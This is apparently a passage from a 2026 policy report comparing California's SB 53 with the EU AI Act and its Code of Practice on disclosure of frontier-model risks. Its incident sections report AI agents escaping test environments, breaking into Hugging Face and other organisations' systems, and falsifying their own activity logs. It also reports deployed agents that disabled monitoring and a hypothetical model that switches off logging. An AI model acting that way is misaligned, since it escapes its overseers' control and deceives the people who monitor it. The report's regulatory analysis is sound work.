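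The Act states these duties briefly. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The chapter on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of them requires 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Cyber offence also covers helping a human hacker, which SB 53's cyberattack wording leaves out.

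### What the AI Office receives

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. For a model with systemic risk, a signatory must be able to supply a detailed description of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safeguards. The signatory must keep these records for at least 10 years after the model goes on the market. Cal OES has no comparable power to ask for a developer's records.

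The signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its safety framework within five business days of approving the framework or an update, without waiting for a request. The framework resembles the one SB 53 requires but must be more specific. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far.

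The fullest document is the Model Report, which a signatory prepares for each model before placing it on the market. Among other things, it must contain:

- how the company built the model, how it has used it, and how it expects people to use it, including for developing or overseeing other models;
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
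- all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods and scoring;
- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- available reports from independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

In California, the company in the earlier example, whose model did alarmingly well on one of six tests for help with biological weapons, might need only a sentence saying that the model didn't cross the company's threshold. In the EU, it would have to include that test result in its Model Report and explain why it still considered the risk acceptable. The AI Office could use the random samples to check whether the company had scored the model's answers sensibly, and it can ask for more samples.

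The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it receives an interim version with the justification without delay. The Code doesn't require the company to wait for the office's approval before release, so the AI Office may still be reading the report while customers use the model.

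A signatory must update the report if something, such as a change in the model's tools or a serious incident, materially undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. SB 53 does not expressly require updates to a transparency report.

Incident reports are the one part of the file that the Act itself tells companies to send unprompted. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, under which providers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

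| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of certain fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. The Code counts the exfiltration of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, whether the model or an outsider takes them. A theft that hurts nobody would therefore probably be reportable in the EU, but not under SB 53.

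### What the public receives

All providers of general-purpose models must publish what the Commission calls a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The summary mainly helps copyright holders find out whether a company may have used their work. It doesn't have to describe tests for dangerous capabilities or their results.

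The public gets information about those tests only through Measure 10.2 of the Code. A signatory must publish summarised versions of its framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must then include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. The signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a suitable reference model.

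The Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, and its glossary doesn't define "necessary", so the signatory decides first. The AI Office can ask for records of the company's key decisions on managing risk, so it could find out why a company published nothing and object. But the Act doesn't separately require companies to publish risk results. If the company still refused to publish, the Commission would probably have to argue that the refusal left a systemic risk badly assessed or mitigated, and the EU courts could make the final decision.

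A broad reading of the condition is quite plausible, because publication often helps to assess or mitigate a risk. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a company's tests, and other developers can check their own models for the faults it reports. Under its own terms, the Code should also be interpreted in light of those two aims. A company could reply that "necessary" means more than "helpful", and that the AI Office and independent evaluators already have what they need. An outsider would struggle to rebut that without seeing the unpublished report.

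Companies can remove text on broader grounds than in California, because "sensitive commercial information" covers more than trade secrets. The trade groups that opposed SB 53 in July 2025 had asked for similarly broad wording. Measure 10.2 also doesn't require the company to mark or explain what it removed. However, the AI Office can compare the summary with the full report, which no California agency can routinely do.

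### Who has signed, and what the others owe

The Commission lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a choice Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

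Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign still has to evaluate its systemic-risk models, assess and mitigate the risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company must demonstrate in some other way that it does this.

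A non-signatory hasn't promised to send a Model Report at release or to publish a summary of one. *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege* (Madden) notes that the Commission can still demand its documentation, including documents on systemic risk. However, someone at the AI Office has to ask for it. California's publication duty is considerably firmer for Meta than the EU's because it doesn't depend on signing anything.

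### Confidentiality and access to documents

Article 78 of the Act governs what the Commission may do with information it obtains. The Commission and anyone else who applies the Act must respect the confidentiality of that information, especially to protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* also lists the effective implementation of the Act as a protected interest. The Code applies Article 78 to everything signatories send to the AI Office under the safety chapter.

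The EU also has a general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. It gives EU citizens, and people and companies based in a member state, a right to request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine someone's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only part of a document needs protection, the Commission must release the rest. Applicants can ask the Commission to reconsider a refusal and then go to court.

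A journalist in the EU could therefore ask the Commission for a Model Report and argue that it should release at least the general findings. The same argument wouldn't work for an internal-use summary in California, because SB 53 exempts the whole document.

The journalist in Paris might still get very little. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), a dispute about a cartel file, the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission may presume such harm for a whole category of investigation documents instead of examining each one. The Commission might claim the same presumption for Model Reports. The journalist could point to *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), in which the court rejected a drug company's argument that the EU's medicines agency had to presume a clinical study report confidential. A Model Report is arguably closer to the study report, since companies file both routinely, whether or not they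 are suspected of wrongdoing. The comparison with the cartel file becomes much stronger once the Commission opens proceedings against the company.

The EU's rules make it easier for government bodies to share information than California's do. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately. The paragraph, reproduced in the guide *Article 78*, refers to authorities of "third countries", so it is unclear whether a state agency such as Cal OES could qualify. Even if it could, SB 53's need-to-know rule might stop it from sending its own summaries in return.

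### Models used only inside a company

The EU rules are weakest on the subject covered by SB 53's confidential summaries to Cal OES. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* reproduces an exemption for research, testing and development activity on AI models before a company places them on the market. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* shows that a provider of a general-purpose model is defined as someone who develops it and places it on the market, and that the definition of such a model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that point.

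An engineer who uses an unreleased model to write billing software isn't researching or testing the model, so the exemption doesn't obviously cover her work. But if the company never places the model on the market, it may not be a provider of that model, and the Act's duties might never apply. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests they would. It excuses some purely internal uses of general-purpose models but provides that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts can use a recital to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

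The Code goes further than the articles. It defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself, and signatories promise to keep developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also run lighter evaluations throughout development at trigger points they set in advance, which could include giving more employees access.

These promises commit the company to more work before release, but not to a separate report on that work. The Model Report describes how the company has used the model, including to build other models, but it isn't due until the model goes on the market. Reports on older models may give the AI Office some earlier hints, because they must describe how the company plans to develop those models further, including with the help of other AI models, and what its more advanced models may be able to do. A company could probably meet this requirement in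 general terms, without saying that 400 engineers already use the successor.

The 2026 break-outs raised questions about how the Act's testing exemption applies in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MLex (2026) reported that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, but that lawmakers and legal experts weren't sure how it applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. Many specialists think the Act doesn't cover these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

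Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who took a middle position. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but considers the Act applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. This works reasonably well for incident reports, because a company can report an escape after it happens. It works less well for risk assessment, because a company has to assess the risk before the test begins, when, on the official's view, the Commission wouldn't yet apply the rules.

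The Hugging Face case may have been unusually easy to bring under the Act. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second, unreleased model. If Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for testing before release can't easily cover it. An escape that involved only an unreleased model would be a harder case. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

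### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A developer with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

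Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission's access to a model may include its weights, its source code and every level of access the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do, so the company can't learn which tests they ran. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before formally opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

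Days before the powers took effect, the office had 36 people in the unit responsible, according to The Next Web. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit. A new panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and people can report suspected breaches through complaint and whistleblower tools, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

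The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more reliable because he represents providers before the office. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the summary of their training content, the only document the public has a right to see, a year after the duty to publish it began.

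The Commission's tone then hardened. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely only on what companies told it.

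By mid-October, the AI Office was looking into the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the inquiry the first test of enforcement. On 6 November, the office sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which incidents had happened in Europe.

In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why the Commission was questioning the two companies again. They had filed incident reports, but the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A duty to report can't help much with incidents a company hasn't noticed. But the AI Office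 could at least demand answers once it saw the gaps. SB 53 doesn't expressly give Cal OES that power.

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed people, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. These people said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which goes further than the official's earlier position. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission hadn't announced a finding that either company broke the Act.

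### California and the EU line by line

The EU column assumes that the company has signed the safety chapter. The California column assumes a large frontier developer.

| Information | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Risk results at release | **Public:** summaries of the assessments made under the framework and of their results. **Cal OES:** no fuller version | **AI Office:** all relevant evaluation results, methods, random samples and the reasons for accepting the risk. **Public:** high-level descriptions, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
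| Third-party testing | **Public:** the extent to which evaluators were involved, which may be "none" | **AI Office:** available evaluators' reports, the access they had, and why the company chose them or used none. **Public:** whatever the evaluators publish |
| Internal-use risk | **Cal OES:** a summary of any assessment, quarterly or on another reasonable schedule, with no minimum content. **Public:** only the general method, in the framework | **AI Office:** a description of how the company has used the model, once the model goes on the market. **Public:** no specific right |
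| Framework | **Public:** the full document, with explained redactions. **Cal OES:** the same version | **AI Office:** the full document, unredacted. **Public:** a summarised version, on the same condition as for risk results |
| Training data | **Public:** nothing under SB 53, but documentation under an older state law | **AI Office:** a description in the Model Report, and technical documentation on request. **Public:** a sufficiently detailed summary of the content |
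| Incidents | **Cal OES:** the date, why the event qualifies, a short statement, and whether it involved internal use. **Legislature and Governor:** anonymised yearly information from 2027 | **AI Office, and national authorities where applicable:** the harm, chain of events, response and root cause. **Public:** no specific right |

California generally requires developers to publish information about released models, and Cal OES receives little beyond information about internal use and incidents. Under the EU's rules, the regulator receives much more than Cal OES does, while the public is entitled to less than in California. The texts of the rules support this contrast for risk results and frameworks, but it needs some qualification for other kinds of information.

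The largest exception is internal use. Cal OES is entitled to a summary of an assessment before a model is released, and even if it never is. The AI Office normally has to wait for the Model Report, which may well contain more about the model's use than a minimal California summary but could arrive many months later. So the EU has more information about models on the market, while California's agency gets earlier warning about unreleased ones, at least on paper.

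Training data is an exception, because the EU gives the public a right to information about it that SB 53 doesn't. That right applies even to providers whose models are far below the threshold for systemic risk.

The public can also learn more from outside evaluators than the Code's publication provisions suggest. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory's disclosure procedure can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators would therefore be in a stronger position than METR was with Claude Opus 5.5, when Anthropic could edit METR's summary, but the public would still see their findings only if they chose to publish them.

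The difference for readers may be small. Large developers sell the same models in California and the EU, and Europeans can read a system card posted for California. As long as SB 53 requires summaries at release, Europeans can read those too, whatever a company decides under Measure 10.2. Californians don't get a similar benefit from the Model Report, because it stays with the AI Office unless the company publishes it. METR's example framework draws on both the Code and SB 53, which suggests that one document can serve both regimes.

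### The model from February under EU rules

The hypothetical company whose engineers start using a new model on 2 February 2027 would have a different timetable in the EU. Suppose it has signed the safety chapter, already sells an older model there, and releases the new one on 20 July, the same day as in California.

In February, the company has to follow its framework, which may call for a light evaluation before 400 engineers get access to the model. The company doesn't have to send the AI Office a report on how the engineers use it. The office may already know that the model exists, because the Act requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. The company could argue that this duty doesn't apply to a model still in development.

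On 15 March, safety staff find that the new model has twice switched off a logging tool. Nobody was harmed, so this probably isn't a serious incident. It could be what the Code calls a near miss, if the model might have caused a serious incident while the tool was off. A near miss with a similar model can be a reason to update the older model's Model Report, but only if it materially undermines the company's case for accepting the older model's risks. If the new model is much more capable, the company could argue that the two aren't similar enough.

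Cal OES gets its quarterly summary on 1 April, but the AI Office gets nothing until the Model Report is due on 20 July, 110 days later. That report must describe the engineers' use of the model and include the evaluation results relevant to loss of control. If the logs of the two cases came from an evaluation and materially help to explain the risk, the company must include them too. With permission to file late, the company could send the full report around 10 August, but its reasons for accepting the risk would still be due without delay.

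People in Europe can read the California transparency report on 20 July. They have a separate claim to a summary of the Model Report only if publication is necessary under Measure 10.2. A researcher could argue that publication is necessary because other companies' models might also switch off their logging tools.

If the model had instead broken into another company's servers in March, the five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach might have applied. The company could argue that the model was exempt because it wasn't yet on the market, but the Commission would probably answer that the exemption ended when the model affected systems in the EU. In California, the company would have to report the same break-in only if it met SB 53's narrower definition of a critical safety incident.

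If the company cancels the release in June, it never has to send the AI Office a Model Report on the new model. The office might learn from the next update on the older model that the company uses "other AI models" in its development work. Cal OES would at least have the April summary, however short.

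## What has the first year shown?

Most of the evidence about compliance with SB 53 in 2026 concerns the documents that developers publish. Outsiders have read and debated these, but they know very little about the confidential internal-use summaries sent to Cal OES. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, so a fair test of the first year is how much evidence the law produced that companies wouldn't have published anyway.

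### The published reports

OpenAI and Anthropic have published system cards with several releases, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It is much harder to check whether every large developer has published a report for every model that needed one. SB 53 doesn't require any agency to keep a list or developers to disclose how many operations they used to train a model. If a company releases a model without a report, readers may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

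Checking a published report against the company's own promises is easier, and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, did this within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

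OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked it. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

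Even on OpenAI's reading, the release was allowed only if the model really lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure this ability, and it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to doubt the tests, but it doesn't prove that the new model exceeded a limit OpenAI had set. The Attorney General would have to prove a breach, so the uncertainty favours OpenAI.

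Good faith could protect OpenAI from liability for what it wrote about the model's autonomy, but not for a failure to follow the framework. A court could still accept OpenAI's reading of the framework and find no breach.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the passage before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The possible fine is also low, at a maximum of $1 million per violation, so the Attorney General would have to establish several violations to reach the millions of dollars Nolan mentions.

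OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't comment on investigations, including whether one existed.

A similar complaint could be harder to make today because a watchdog would first have to find the broken promise in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework rather than in its Preparedness Framework.

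The Midas Project could make its case within days because both the promise and the system card were public. It couldn't have done this with an internal-use summary, because those are sent to Cal OES confidentially.

### What Cal OES has said

By the end of November 2026, a large developer that filed on the first day of each quarter would have submitted three summaries, in April, July and October. Searches of news coverage and the web found no figure for how many summaries Cal OES had received.

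Legislators had several opportunities to ask about the internal-use summaries. On 10 August, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on frontier AI and cybersecurity. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists SB 53's requirements for frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It omits the summaries, although the incidents that worried legislators had begun inside the companies, so a member who relied on the paper wouldn't have known the summaries existed.

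Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, testified that day about incident reports. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the San Francisco news site Mission Local, quotes him on one incident but does not give the number of catastrophic-risk summaries sent to Cal OES.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her committee had analysed the bill in detail, so if she couldn't tell, seven months after the law took effect, whether companies were complying, an ordinary reader probably couldn't either. Her remark isn't evidence that companies were breaking the law.

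CalMatters mentions a Senate hearing in October and quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who said auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (KALW, 2026) reports that State Senator Josh Becker held a two-day forum with AI experts. This may be the same event as the Senate hearing. A search found no testimony by Cal OES at that hearing. On 27 October, the Assembly held an oversight hearing specifically on the outcomes of SB 53. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that lawmakers questioned company executives and experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents.

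Without a figure, outsiders can't tell whether a company filed three detailed summaries, assessed nothing, or made an assessment and kept it to itself. OpenAI's statement in February that it was complying with SB 53 doesn't help much, because it didn't mention the summaries and, on a quarterly schedule, the first one wasn't due until about April.

Michael Chen, who wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and others, has since moved to Cal OES, which is a small sign that the agency has been acquiring expertise. His move doesn't establish that he or anyone else there reads the summaries.

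### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The California Assembly dates the agents' activity on the internet to between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. One of the two models involved was already public, and the other was unreleased.

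At the August hearing, Snow said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report. The table compares the facts with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What is known about the attack | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury | No |
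| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A cyberattack that no human directed, but no reported deaths and no reported loss near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | A clear loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, with materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents falsified parts of their own activity logs | Arguable |

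Snow was clearly right about the first three. The fourth is more difficult. SB 53 excludes some evaluations, but only under the deception ground, and only if they were designed to elicit deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But by KQED's own account, OpenAI designed this test to measure how good its models are at hacking.

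OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the usual safeguards switched off encourages a model to hide its actions. This is a reasonable defense for deceiving the test's target, but a weaker one for falsifying logs if they misled OpenAI's own staff.

The attack would also have to demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Its aim seems to have been to get the answers to the agents' test, which is far less serious than causing 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss. But OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Having said this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the attack revealed no additional risk.

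Snow also spoke before much of the relevant evidence was public. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their investigation in late August, about two weeks after the hearing. Mission Local attributes the finding about falsified logs to METR. Cal OES may have known more than the public did, since an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. In its statement for the September article, Cal OES correctly said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but it did not address whether these agents had deceived OpenAI.

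If the attack qualified, OpenAI had 15 days to report it. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, so the report would have been due by 5 August. The deadline could be later if OpenAI discovered the falsified logs only during the investigation.

Anthropic's incidents fit the definition less well. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru describes three cases in which someone mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models got into real organisations' systems, but on her account they mistook those systems for part of the exercise and didn't deceive Anthropic.

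### Which documents had to mention the attack?

If Cal OES is right that no incident report was due, none of SB 53's four documents clearly had to mention Hugging Face.

The internal-use summary comes closest to covering the attack. OpenAI had to send one to Cal OES only if it assessed the catastrophic risk after the attack and if testing counts as internal use. Even then, OpenAI could have reported its overall conclusion without naming Hugging Face.

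The transparency report for the public model was due before the attack, and OpenAI had no express duty to update it. If OpenAI releases the other model, it would have to include the attack in that model's report only if the risk assessments relied on the attack and leaving it out would make the summary misleading.

The framework doesn't have to record events, but if OpenAI materially changed it because of the attack, an honest justification for the change would probably mention the attack.

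Cal OES's first yearly report on incidents may not fill the gap either, since Cal OES has said the attack didn't qualify.

The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face detected and disclosed it, and OpenAI then chose to explain its part. KQED contrasts this with data breaches, which California requires hacked companies to reveal. It also reports that Wiener thinks SB 53 is still strong but his work isn't finished. He later told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack.

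### What developers have published about internal use

Voluntary disclosure has produced much more information about models inside companies than SB 53 has. After the attack, OpenAI published a technical report and gave METR and Redwood Research access for their own investigation.

That investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it can't establish whether OpenAI should have stopped them earlier. An internal-use assessment from the spring, if OpenAI made one, might help answer that.

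In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) relays both disclosures from the Attorney General's complaint.

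The October case closely resembles the hypothetical case of a model switching off a logging tool. The agents were deployed inside the company, so this was more clearly internal use than the Hugging Face case. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk, it had to send Cal OES a summary of that assessment. The public found out about the case because OpenAI chose to publish it.

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Guru testified that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 of its test logs because of the Hugging Face attack. The rate was very low, at about one incident for every 47,000 logs, but intruders still got into three organisations' systems.

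Anthropic's review also supports the argument for publishing internal findings. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records for the same problem, and it found instances there. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, Anthropic would have had no reason to look unless Cal OES passed on a warning. Hugging Face's own disclosure would have revealed an attack, but not that it came from a laboratory's test.

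Voluntary disclosure has gaps. KQED pointed out in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI didn't mean they had had none. Meta had disclosed incidents of its own by early September. That month, Reuters connected OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed, according to Mission Local.

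### The Attorney General's suit against OpenAI

On 4 August, attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI about the attack, saying the company may have violated older state and federal laws, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Their letter, the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), relied on facts that were already public.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

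Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. He also alleges that it misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. His office counts the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and said it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

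CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists two grounds for the lawsuit: public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press describe the case similarly, and none of the three reports lists SB 53 as a ground. News reports don't always list every claim, so the complaint may still include it. SB 53 could also support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because that law covers unlawful practices too, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes.

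Bonta may have had good reasons not to build the case on SB 53. Cal OES had said publicly that the attack wasn't reportable, which would make it hard to seek a penalty for failing to report it. His claim that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive is closer to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, but that ban doesn't cover every promise about safety and has a good-faith exception. SB 53 also lets him seek only a civil penalty. According to the Associated Press, he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

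The suit also gives some indication of how much the state knew. Bonta's office said the scope of the problem wasn't fully known because OpenAI hadn't answered its detailed questions. The Vanguard USA relays a passage from the complaint, first reported by CyberScoop, in which Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

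By then, OpenAI would have reached three quarterly filing dates under SB 53. If its summaries had described the 80 incidents in detail and Cal OES had shared them, Bonta's office would presumably have had fewer questions. The summaries may have said little, or OpenAI may have had no assessment to summarise. Cal OES may have withheld them under the need-to-know rule. Bonta's lawyers may even have read the summaries and found the answers inadequate. A public complaint wouldn't necessarily show this, because he couldn't easily quote confidential summaries in it.

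## Which changes to the split have been proposed or adopted?

California passed two laws in 2026 that could help outsiders check what developers report about catastrophic risk, but neither requires developers to disclose anything new to the public or the state. The larger changes are still only recommendations. Most would let officials see much more of what happens inside a company, but few would clearly let the public see it too.

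### The two auditor laws

In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. The system, which the California Senate describes as voluntary, takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the state's Government Operations Agency. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check whether a model complies with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

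Neither law requires a company to use an auditor, as CalMatters points out. So in 2027 a developer can still send Cal OES a summary of its internal-use risk assessment that no outsider has compared with the full assessment.

A company that hires an auditor may learn little if it asks only about compliance. SB 53 sets no minimum content for a summary, so an auditor could correctly find that a single sentence ("we found the risk acceptable") complies. To assess safety, the auditor would also have to ask whether that finding was right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a draft from June, makes a similar distinction between "minimum compliance" and "advanced safety" standards. Under that draft, a new state commission would have written both kinds, and a company wouldn't have become liable merely by failing to meet a standard. Technology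 trade associations still opposed the draft.

Certified verifiers will also not be available for some time. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for verification organisations. A second deadline, 1 December 2027, seems to be for the auditor registry.

### What Newsom asked for in September

Newsom signed the order on 18 September, after the summer's break-outs, and used most of it to look for stronger law. He gave the agency until 16 November to advise on four possible amendments:

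- placing verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations;
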